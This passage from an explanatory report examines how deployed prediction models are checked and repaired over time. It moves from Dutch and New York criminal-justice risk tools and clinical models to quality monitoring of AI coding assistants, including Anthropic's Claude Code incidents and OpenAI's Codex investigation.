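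The lack of a clear owner explains much of the Dutch case. Three organisations share probation work, and the Inspectorate found that no single person or body was responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered, and staff gave advice on maintenance only as questions came up. In New York, by contrast, CJA had its own research department. *CJA's New Release-Recommendation System* (Siddiqi, 2004) described the research behind the 2003 tool, and *An Evaluation of CJA's New Release-Recommendation System* (Siddiqi, 2007) followed three years later. The tool then stayed in use for another twelve years. The research unit behind the federal Salient Factor Score kept testing it, but having such a unit does not ensure that anybody acts on the results.

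Cost explains the slow replacement of tools better than it explains the lack of checks. New York's update involved two research teams, a design firm, an expert council, public consultation and records from several agencies, and the new tool reached the courts almost four years after the last arrest in the data. But CJA already had the interview answers and the records of missed hearings, and one analyst could have tabulated them every year. Even a cheap check can lead to an expensive repair, and the Dutch service has already asked the ministry for money to make its improvements. Managers who know they cannot afford a new tool may therefore have little reason to find out whether they need one.

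CJA had developed the 2003 tool itself, and OxRec's formulas were public, so control by an outside vendor does not explain either lapse. In the Netherlands, the developers arguably had too little control. They would probably have caught the swap if their contract had required them to test the finished software.

Cutoffs fixed in policy matter more in New York. Statisticians may think officials should review a cutoff, while officials assume it came from the research, so neither group reviews it. Judges seem to have coped by ignoring much of the tool's advice. In 2014 they released 65 per cent of defendants without bail at the first hearing, although it recommended this for only 35 per cent. This limited the harm, but it probably also made updating the outdated cutoffs seem less urgent.

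The explanation that best fits both cases is that agencies faced no penalty for missing a check. The Dutch service had no plan for periodic tests and kept using OxRec undisturbed until an outside inspectorate read the code. In New York, a state requirement that bail tools be "regularly revalidated" took effect only in January 2020, after the new tool was in use. Two failures don't prove this explanation, though. Stronger evidence would come from comparing them with agencies that did face a penalty, to see whether those agencies kept checking.

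New York may provide some of that evidence. On its web page *Release Assessment*, CJA promises to regularly assess and validate the new tool and update it if necessary. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023 and found that the tool recommended release in 88 per cent of cases. That shows how the agency used the tool, but not whether its predictions were right. In 2026 the agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* still listed eight factors from the original analysis. Their weights come from arrests between 2009 and 2013, so the newest of those cases are about thirteen years old.

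### Reasons not to revise too often

Frequent revision can make a tool worse if the agency has little data. In a county that releases 500 defendants a year, of whom 10 per cent miss court in the long run, chance alone could easily put one year's rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent. If the county adjusted its predictions to each year's figure, it would mostly be following noise. It would do better to pool several years of data or to share a test with similar counties.

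Revising a tool also treats similar people differently depending on when they are arrested. New York's revision changed the recommendation for at least half of all defendants. CJA introduced the new tool in Manhattan on 12 November 2019 and in Staten Island on 2 December, so for three weeks two people with the same record and charge could get opposite recommendations in different boroughs. Defendants could fairly call this arbitrary, but keeping the old tool would have meant continuing to advise against releasing tens of thousands of people who were likely to return to court. Consistency does not seem a good enough reason to do that.

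Each revision can also introduce coding mistakes. OxRec's faults arose when the service put it into its own software. Two of the errors cancelled each other out, so fixing only one could have made the scores less accurate. The Inspectorate therefore recommended checking the software again after every change.

These objections are to changing a tool and hardly apply to testing one. An agency could compare predictions with outcomes every year and decide in advance how large or persistent an error must be before it recalibrates the tool. In New York, where the tool's ranking of people by risk had stayed accurate, such a test would have shown the need for new cutoffs long before anyone needed new questions.

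The agency should also consider what would replace the tool. While OxRec is out of use, Dutch staff are to rely on structured professional judgement, with a colleague reviewing the advice. This may be no more accurate. Staff often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend, and the service introduced OxRec partly to give them some feedback. In its training material, the service compared their judgement without the tool to tossing a coin. Human judgement can also go out of date, and years of seeing wrong scores may have distorted staff's sense of what a normal risk is.

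Nobody knows whether OxRec with its faults was better or worse than staff working alone. The government wants to bring the tool back once the service has corrected it. During the pause, the service could record staff's own estimates as percentages and compare them with reoffending two years later. That would give it a measure of unaided judgement to compare with the repaired tool.

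## How is a deployed predictive model checked today?

The closest modern counterparts of parole and bail scores are the clinical prediction models used in hospitals. A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood tests and earlier admissions, and estimates the chance of one defined event, such as dying in hospital or being readmitted within 30 days. Many of these models are built with machine learning, but analysts can check them in the same way as a risk instrument, by comparing predicted probabilities with outcomes. Hospitals can often do this sooner than courts, because many of their outcomes are known within days or weeks.

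Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they check them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 79 per cent had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58 per cent had done so for all or most. Another 18 per cent answered "don't know". This looks much better than the record in New York and the Netherlands, but the hospitals were reporting on themselves, about half of those invited did not respond, and a single test after launch could count as a yes. Three-quarters named more than one body as responsible for evaluation, which may be a safeguard or may mean that each body leaves the job to another.

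Developers seem to plan for monitoring less often. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. The figures are compatible, since a hospital can monitor a tool whose developer has no plan. There is little direct evidence on how well any of this monitoring works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of the research, found that the best evidence came from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

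### Have the inputs changed?

Dolin and colleagues propose checking a model's inputs with a formal test of whether recent patients differ from the original ones by more than chance would explain. For a single number such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 50 per cent of the original patients were under 60 and 38 per cent of the recent ones are, the gap at that age is 12 percentage points. Other tests compare many inputs at once, so they can detect a new combination of age and diagnosis even if neither has changed by itself. These tests need more data as the number of inputs grows.

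A statistically significant change may not matter, because with 100,000 patients in each period, even a gap of less than one percentage point is significant. Covariate shift can leave predictions accurate, and concept shift can make them inaccurate without changing the inputs. An input test therefore gives analysts a reason to investigate, but it cannot show whether the model still works.

A simple count of a model's alerts can be just as informative, and it doesn't require outcome data. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that produced 43 per cent more alerts in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Staff then temporarily turned it off.

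Missing data can be another early sign. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release, while the models and their cutoffs stayed the same. In the systems for predicting sepsis and sudden deterioration, inputs such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results were increasingly missing when the model ran. Calibration tended to be worse in periods with more missing inputs, but was only weakly and inconsistently associated with changes in patients' demographics. The study covers only four systems, and two things that both get worse over time will often be correlated even if neither affects the other. Still, counting empty fields is easy and would also reveal a broken data feed.

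### Following calibration and AUC

Once outcomes are known, analysts can track the AUC and compare predicted with actual rates. Kopanitsa measured calibration with a slope calculated on the log-odds scale. This slope falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 90 per cent have an actual risk of about 83 per cent, and those predicted at 10 per cent have a risk of about 17 per cent.

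| System | Usual wait for outcomes | AUC: before release | First six months | Later | Slope: before release | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sudden deterioration | 1–3 days | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

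In systems A and B, the calibration slope fell clearly in the first six months while the AUC hardly moved, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration changed earlier and more consistently across the systems, but in system D the AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months while the slope, at 0.95, was still compatible with no change. Hospitals should therefore track both measures.

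Longer studies of single models also show that a model can keep ranking people about equally well while its probabilities become less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6 per cent and 4.1 per cent of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6 per cent, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8 per cent. The predicted risk had therefore grown from about 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Patients had become older and scored as higher risk, while surgery and aftercare had improved.

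More complex models also lose calibration over time. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven regression and machine-learning methods on admissions to American veterans' hospitals. All seven kept their ranking ability but lost calibration, though random forests and neural networks lost less than the regressions. Van Calster and colleagues report that kidney injury models built on 2003 data had AUCs of around 0.75 through 2012 but increasingly overestimated risk, as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent.

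Analysts also have to decide how large an error matters. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the hospital sets in advance, or whether it has dropped below a fixed minimum. A hospital that uses only the first test could accept a model that was poor from the start, and one that uses only the second could miss a good model's decline until its performance fell below the minimum.

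### How long can an error stay hidden?

Suppose a model gives a group of people a 20 per cent risk, but their true rate is now 15 per cent. If analysts know the outcomes of *n* people in the group, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / n)

With 100 outcomes, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so the five-point error is only 1.4 standard errors. With 400 outcomes, the standard error is 1.8 points and the error is 2.8 standard errors. Analysts usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, so they would detect this error about a quarter of the time with 100 outcomes and about three-quarters of the time with 400.

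A delay in learning outcomes lengthens the wait. Suppose each outcome takes two years to learn, as with many risk instruments, and the new rate applies to everyone assessed from a certain day.

| People assessed in the group each year | Wait for 100 outcomes | Wait for 400 outcomes | People given the wrong risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 years | 10 years | 500 |
| 200 | 2.5 years | 4 years | 800 |
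| 1,000 | 2.1 years | 2.4 years | 2,400 |

The small agency spends most of its ten years waiting for enough people, so pooling data with similar agencies would help. The large agency spends nearly all of its wait on the label delay, so more data would hardly help, and it needs an outcome that arrives sooner. By comparison, a hospital that predicts 30-day readmission for 1,000 such patients a year would have 400 outcomes in about six months.

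Some analysts use an early outcome in place of a later one, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that such substitutes can become less reliable over time. Ohlin's parole-period ratio had the same weakness.

### Limiting false alarms

The more often an analyst tests a model, the more likely they are to find an error that does not exist. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the analyst runs it on new data every quarter for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Testing many subgroups at once causes the same problem.

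Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, offer one solution. A common type is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small errors until they are too large to be chance. Take the group with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, and suppose the outcomes of 50 people arrive each quarter:

1. Subtract the actual number of events from the predicted number, which is 10.
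2. Subtract a further 1.25 as an allowance for chance. This is half of the shortfall that the analyst wants to detect.
3. Add the result to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it is negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit, here 8.5.

While the true rate is 20 per cent, the allowance tends to pull the total back to zero, and a false alarm occurs about once every 25 years on average. If the rate falls to 15 per cent, the total rises by an average of 1.25 a quarter, and the alarm comes after about seven quarters of outcomes. This is slightly sooner than the eight quarters it takes to collect 400 outcomes, and the analyst can check the chart every quarter without raising the false alarm rate. But if each outcome takes two years to arrive, the alarm still comes almost four years after the change. A better chart can shorten only the wait after the first outcomes arrive.

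*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) extends this method to models that developers keep updating, while controlling the false alarm rate. The extended method assumes that outcomes are available immediately, which is reasonable for some hospital models but not for courts.

Dolin and colleagues also consider Bayesian methods, which calculate the probability that a change has occurred at each point in time. These methods give a natural measure of uncertainty, but they depend on a good prior estimate of how often changes happen, which hospitals rarely have.

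### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating a model's accuracy from its inputs alone, without waiting for outcomes that may take years, requires an assumption about what kind of shift has occurred. Any method that estimates accuracy correctly when only the mix of inputs has changed will be wrong when the base rate has changed, and vice versa.

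The invented instrument from the opening section shows why. When the designers built it, 400 people were in the low group, 300 in the medium and 300 in the high. Later the group sizes were 500, 300 and 200. Suppose an analyst knows these later sizes but not the later arrests.

If the analyst assumes covariate shift, the arrest rates in the groups are still 10, 40 and 80 per cent. The expected number of arrests is 50 + 120 + 160 = 330. If the analyst assumes label shift, people who are arrested still have the same mix of scores as before, and so do people who are not. At the start, the low group contained 10 per cent of the people who were arrested and 60 per cent of those who were not. It now contains 50 per cent of everyone, so the new base rate π must satisfy

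0.5 = 0.1π + 0.6(1 − π)

This gives π = 0.2, or 200 arrests. The other two groups give the same answer. If a court treats a high score as a prediction of arrest and any other score as a prediction of no arrest, its accuracy is 79 per cent under the first assumption and 84 per cent under the second. Both assumptions fit the available data perfectly, so it is impossible to tell which is right without observing the arrests.

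Researchers have tried many other assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists methods that use the model's own confidence, require the analyst to know the new base rate, or require a rough idea of which inputs have shifted. The paper's method assumes that the base rate and a few inputs can change together. This assumption is more realistic, but the method would still miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes like the one in Chicago.

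A small sample of real outcomes is a much safer basis for an estimate. Prediction-powered inference uses a model to predict the outcome of every case, then corrects the predictions using the cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose a model predicts that 12 per cent of 10,000 patients have a disease, but in a random sample of 500 patients whose true diagnosis is known, the predicted rate is three percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 9 per cent. The estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor, though it will then be less precise.

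The people whose outcomes are recorded may not be a random sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in high-income areas, who may be more likely to have a recorded diagnosis because they can get to appointments more easily. Analysts can correct for this if they can estimate each person's chance of having a recorded outcome, but not for people whose chance is zero, such as defendants whom every judge detains.

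### From a small repair to a new model

When a check finds an error, analysts can start with the smallest repair and go further only if the data require it. Most small repairs have the form

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old)

*Shifting the intercept* means estimating *a* and keeping *b* at 1. Correcting a predicted risk of 20 per cent to 15 per cent requires an *a* of −0.35, which also lowers a risk of 50 per cent to 41 per cent. *Rescaling the slope* means estimating *b* as well, which pulls in predictions that are too extreme or spreads out those that are too moderate. *Refitting* gives every input a new weight, and *replacing* the model means rebuilding it from scratch.

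*Learning from drops* (2026), a review of cancer tests, recommends fitting new weights when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed substantially, and smaller repairs when the model still ranks people well. The choice also depends on how much recent data is available, because each extra weight must be estimated from it.

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested these repairs on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8 per cent died, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2 per cent died. They tested updates every quarter, when about 60 new deaths were available, and at longer intervals of up to two years. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between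 the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Repair | Numbers estimated each time | Brier score, quarterly | AUC, quarterly | Slope, quarterly | Slope, every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Shift the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.755 |
| Shift and rescale | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.570 |

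Refitting the model every quarter was no better than leaving it unchanged on the Brier score, and it made the ranking worse. The slope of 0.021 means the differences between patients' predicted risks had almost no relation to their real risks. The refitted model had about four deaths per parameter, so it mostly fit noise. It improved with two years of data but never outperformed shifting the intercept alone.

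The gain from any repair was modest in absolute terms. Predicting the overall death rate of 13.2 per cent for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.115, better than the old model and only slightly worse than the best repair. Updating would also be harder in practice than it was in the study. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a hospital would have to wait a year to learn who had survived. Because the death rate was falling steadily, real updates would always have been somewhat out of date.

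Updating can also make a model worse when nothing has changed. In a simulation with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method left calibration slightly further from its target than no updating did. This is a reason to update only when a check finds a problem. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that does this for COVID-19 patients in New York. After every 500 new patients, the system measured calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model only if the error exceeded a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals, but this was while treatment and survival were changing quickly.

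Davis and colleagues tested automatic repair over a longer period, on 1.74 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. They trained random forests on cases from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and followed the models until 2023. A drift detector compared recent calibration errors with earlier ones and raised an alarm when the errors grew. The system used a second test to select the mildest adequate repair, from a new intercept to a more flexible recalibration. Over ten years, it recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

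The repairs kept all three models better calibrated, but other results were mixed. At a fixed cutoff, the original pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, and the decline was larger for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. It also improved calibration more for men than for women, probably because men made up 91 per cent of the cases and the system monitored everyone together. A hospital that wants a model to work for a small group has to check that group separately, which brings back the sample-size problem.

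Some developers let a model learn from every new batch of cases. Dolin and colleagues object that this requires a steady supply of outcomes, can fit the model to noise, and makes it hard to tell which version produced a given prediction. Scheduled updates avoid the last problem. Davis and colleagues report that every six months the American College of Surgeons retrains the model it uses to compare hospitals, and that it recently replaced the learning method in its public risk calculator.

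### When success looks like failure

A hospital can make a good model look wrong by preventing the events the model predicts, just as a court can by helping its high-risk defendants. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30 per cent risk of readmission, and the hospital sends nurses to visit them at home. The visits prevent a third of the readmissions, so 200 patients return instead of 300. The model appears to overpredict by half, although it was right about how many would have returned without the visits.

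An automatic repair would now make things worse. It would lower the predicted risk to 20 per cent, and if the hospital sends nurses only to patients with a risk above 25 per cent, the visits would stop and readmissions would go back up to 300. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives a real model that could be affected. QRISK3 estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, and doctors prescribe statins to people with high scores. A version retrained on later records would therefore underestimate the risk of similar people who are not taking statins.

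This also complicates the evidence of drift. Kopanitsa's systems A and B warned staff about patients who might be deteriorating or developing sepsis. If staff acted on the warnings and prevented some of the worst outcomes, the highest predictions would look too high and the slope would fall, as it did. The study measured the models' performance but not the effect of treatment, so it cannot show how much of the decline was real. EuroSCORE's overprediction may also be partly due to better care, though general improvements in surgery would have lowered deaths even if nobody had used the score.

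*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* suggests monitoring only the patients who received standard care. This works if doctors choose whom to treat based on recorded facts, or if any bias in their choices stays constant over time. It works poorly when doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, because few untreated patients are left for checking whether high scores are right. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that analysts should first decide which causal question they want to answer, since this determines whether they can rely on ordinary records or need an experiment.

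A hold-out group is a simple experiment of this kind. The hospital chooses some patients at random and does not show their scores to doctors. These patients can still have any treatment, but the score does not affect the decision. Suppose the hospital holds out 200 of the 1,000 patients, and assume for simplicity that doctors send none of them a nurse without seeing the score. About 60 of them return, or 30 per cent, which shows that the model is still right. Among the other 800, about 160 return, or 20 per cent. The difference of ten percentage points is the benefit of using the score. It is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Analysts can also retrain the model on the hold-out group, because its predictions did not affect those patients' outcomes.

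### Is it right to hold patients out?

If a score helps doctors, hiding it from some of them harms their patients for the benefit of others. In the example, a nurse's visit would have kept about 20 of the 200 held-out patients from returning to hospital. Chislett and colleagues accept that this may conflict with a doctor's duty to act in each patient's interest, particularly if the patients have not consented.

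Their main reply is that having no hold-out group could harm more people, because the retrained score would become less accurate for everyone and the harm would keep growing. In the example, stopping the visits would cause 100 extra readmissions for every 1,000 patients, compared with 20 for the hold-out group. But this assumes the hospital retrains the model carelessly. If it recorded every visit, it could try to estimate what would have happened without the visits. Chislett and colleagues respond that records are often too poor for this, at least in Britain, and that nobody can say exactly how far a score influenced a doctor's decision. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) adds that patients who happened to go untreated are not a substitute for a hold-out group, because doctors may have thought them safe for reasons that the record does not mention.

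A stronger reply, for new models, is that nobody knows whether the held-out patients are losing anything until a trial has shown that the score helps. Even an accurate score can do harm, as in the hypothetical radiotherapy example. This reply no longer holds once there is good evidence of a benefit. It is stronger in bail courts, where a high score can lead to a defendant's detention, so defendants without a score are not clearly worse off.

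Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model retrained on them could be wrong for everyone else. A hospital group could instead hold out whole hospitals at random. Doctors in each hospital could then treat all their patients alike, but the quality of care would depend on where people live, and a few hospitals might not represent the rest.

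The objection is most serious when a missed prediction could be fatal. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* treats the size of the hold-out group as a trade-off between the harm to the people in it and the benefit of a better model for everyone else. This assumes that the harm of leaving one person without a score is finite. If a hospital considers it unacceptable to leave even one patient without a score, it cannot have a hold-out group and will have to accept less accurate scores for all its patients.

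## What can be monitored in a general-purpose AI system?

Courts and hospitals can check their models because each prediction concerns one defined event, which later happens or does not. An assistant built on a large language model might draft a cover letter, explain a blood test and repair a computer program. No later event shows whether the cover letter was good. Usually nobody records whether the explanation of the blood test was right. The program is the easiest to check because programs often come with automatic tests, but a program can pass its tests and still be badly written.

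The assistant has no fixed population of cases either. A pretrial agency scores nearly everyone arrested in its area, whereas users choose what to ask an assistant and may leave after a bad answer. This makes any overall measure of quality hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 60 per cent of coding requests and 90 per cent of all others. If coding grows from 30 to 50 per cent of requests, the overall success rate falls from 81 to 75 per cent, even though the rate for each kind of request is unchanged.

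### Four sources of change

An assistant's answers can change from one day to the next, unlike the points on a bail form. Often this is because the provider, the company that runs the assistant, has released a retrained model, changed how long the model reasons before answering, or edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation).

A model's answers can also change because of the computers and software that run it. Three infrastructure faults affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected lower-quality responses. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, recorded that one fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and at first affected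 a small percentage of requests to the model Sonnet 4. That share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Users may bring new tasks, or do old tasks in new ways. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) describes this for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Over time, users were connecting it to more outside tools, and more sessions were using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and starts again from the summary. Tests showed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session increased.

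Finally, the world can change after a model's training ends. A model that learned last year's tax thresholds may keep giving them after the law changes, unless it looks up the new ones.

Only new tasks and a changing world resemble drift in a risk instrument, because they can make an unchanged system less accurate. In the notation used earlier for bail forms, new tasks change P(x), while a new tax law causes concept shift by changing the right answer for a given *x*. A new system prompt is more like a revised form, and a server fault more like the swapped formulas in OxRec. A provider can keep a dated record of its own changes and reverse the harmful ones, but it has no such record of changes in its users' work or in the law.

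### What practitioners told NIST

To learn what makes monitoring hard, Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme into the six categories of monitoring listed in the opening section. Workshop participants talked relatively more about how people interact with a system, while the papers covered security more.

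Much of the difficulty in checking whether a system still works as intended came from a lack of ground truth. Without answers known to be correct, evaluators often cannot reliably tell whether a model's output is right. Participants also asked whether anyone had established baselines and wanted thresholds for how far performance could move before someone had to act. A court that revalidates a bail tool can start from the rates its developers published, but a general-purpose assistant comes with no predicted success rate for tax questions or cover letters.

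Participants mostly raised questions about drift. One asked how to detect when a model becomes stale, and another asked how to monitor drift when a provider intervenes soon after each finding. Frequent intervention leaves few stable periods to compare. If answers are worse in June than in May but the provider edited the prompt twice in between, an analyst may not be able to tell whether drift or the edits caused the decline.

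Records are often scattered. One answer may depend on several servers and outside tools, each with its own log. Developers, hosting companies and the businesses that build on a model each have only part of the information, and privacy commitments to business customers can prevent them from sharing it. When employees use AI through personal accounts, their employer may have no record of it.

Participants also said that companies have little incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, or to report incidents that make them look bad. Competition pushes companies to move fast, but one participant described waiting months for permission to run even low-risk studies with people. Checks lapsed at New York's bail agency and the Dutch probation service even though neither competed for customers.

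The NIST findings list problems that practitioners named, so they do not show how common or serious each one is. The literature review also includes no papers from after June 2025. Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI since then give more direct evidence of what monitoring can miss.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Programmers use Claude Code to write and edit software with Anthropic's models. In March 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

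| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Time in use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days | Less intelligent answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days | Poorer code |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because some users had waited so long for answers that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, the new setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter for most tasks. Anthropic explained the change to users on screen. It therefore knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. Like setting the cutoffs in New York's bail tool, this was a choice between competing aims that could not be settled by measuring accuracy. Users could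 have switched back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can refer to it later. Anthropic meant to delete the older parts once, when a user returned after more than an hour, so that the session would cost less to resume. But the software deleted them again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. As Claude kept working, it had less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

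This code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's staff used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which a short automatic test is unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

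Even if every success and failure had been recorded accurately, the overall success rate might not have revealed such a bug. Suppose 5 per cent of sessions sit idle for an hour, and the success rate in those sessions falls from 70 to 50 per cent. The overall rate then falls only from 70 to 69 per cent. About 200 idle sessions would be enough to show the problem clearly, but only if an analyst thought to examine them separately.

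The length limit was 25 words between actions and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic immediately reversed the change. The company could have caught the problem before release if its routine tests had been broader.

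Anthropic learned of these problems from user complaints. It began investigating in early March, but at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither tests nor internal use reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints described inconsistent symptoms for about six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Several customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune (2026) reported.

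Engineers could have counted one symptom of the bug without judging any answers. Deleting reasoning made requests miss the cache, which stores recently processed text so that the next request doesn't have to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An alarm for unusual numbers of cache misses might have led engineers to the bug earlier, just as a jump in alerts can reveal a problem with a hospital's sepsis model.

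Outside researchers would have struggled to find any of these problems by testing the models directly. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access the models, so a test through the API would have found nothing wrong.

This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders lack the logs to check it. Fortune quotes a user who welcomed the explanation but did not trust that the company had resolved every issue. Still, the account is unusually specific about dates and causes and includes details that reflect badly on the company's testing.

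### When complaints have no single cause

OpenAI's investigation of Codex was less conclusive. Public complaints increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, but the company saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use or its main product statistics. Tibo and colleagues assigned a group of engineers to spend a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time.

The team tested each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which they removed. They also fixed a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it had affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. They found no decline when they tested recent prompt changes and web search. They concluded that the complaints came from a combination of small faults and changes in how people used the tool, rather than from a single large fault. New features such as compaction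 had encouraged some of those changes.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to prove, because the team did not estimate how much each cause contributed. The team may also have missed something. Early tests in the Claude Code case also found nothing, but engineers later identified specific faults. Failing to reproduce a complaint is therefore weak evidence that the system is working normally, especially if the tests do not match the conditions in which people use it.

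### Running the same test again

The simplest form of monitoring is to rerun a set of tasks with known answers every week or after every update. If the tasks, conditions and grading stay the same, a lasting fall in the score must come from the model, its instructions or the infrastructure. Because the test is fixed, it cannot detect new tasks or changes in the world. If a tax threshold changes, for example, an assistant that gives last year's figure will still be marked correct until someone updates the answer key.

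Small declines are also hard to distinguish from chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a provider runs 500 coding tasks before and after an update. Forty tasks that used to pass now fail, and 25 that used to fail now pass, for a net loss of 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points. If the update had made no difference, the 65 changes would split about evenly, and the standard error of the net loss would be √65, or about 8 tasks. The loss is just under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. With 2,000 tasks and the same proportions, the loss would be 3.7 standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance.

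An early study of changes in ChatGPT shows how the choice of questions can mislead. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test contained no composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". If each version said "prime" as often for composites as for primes, both would have scored 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of the two.

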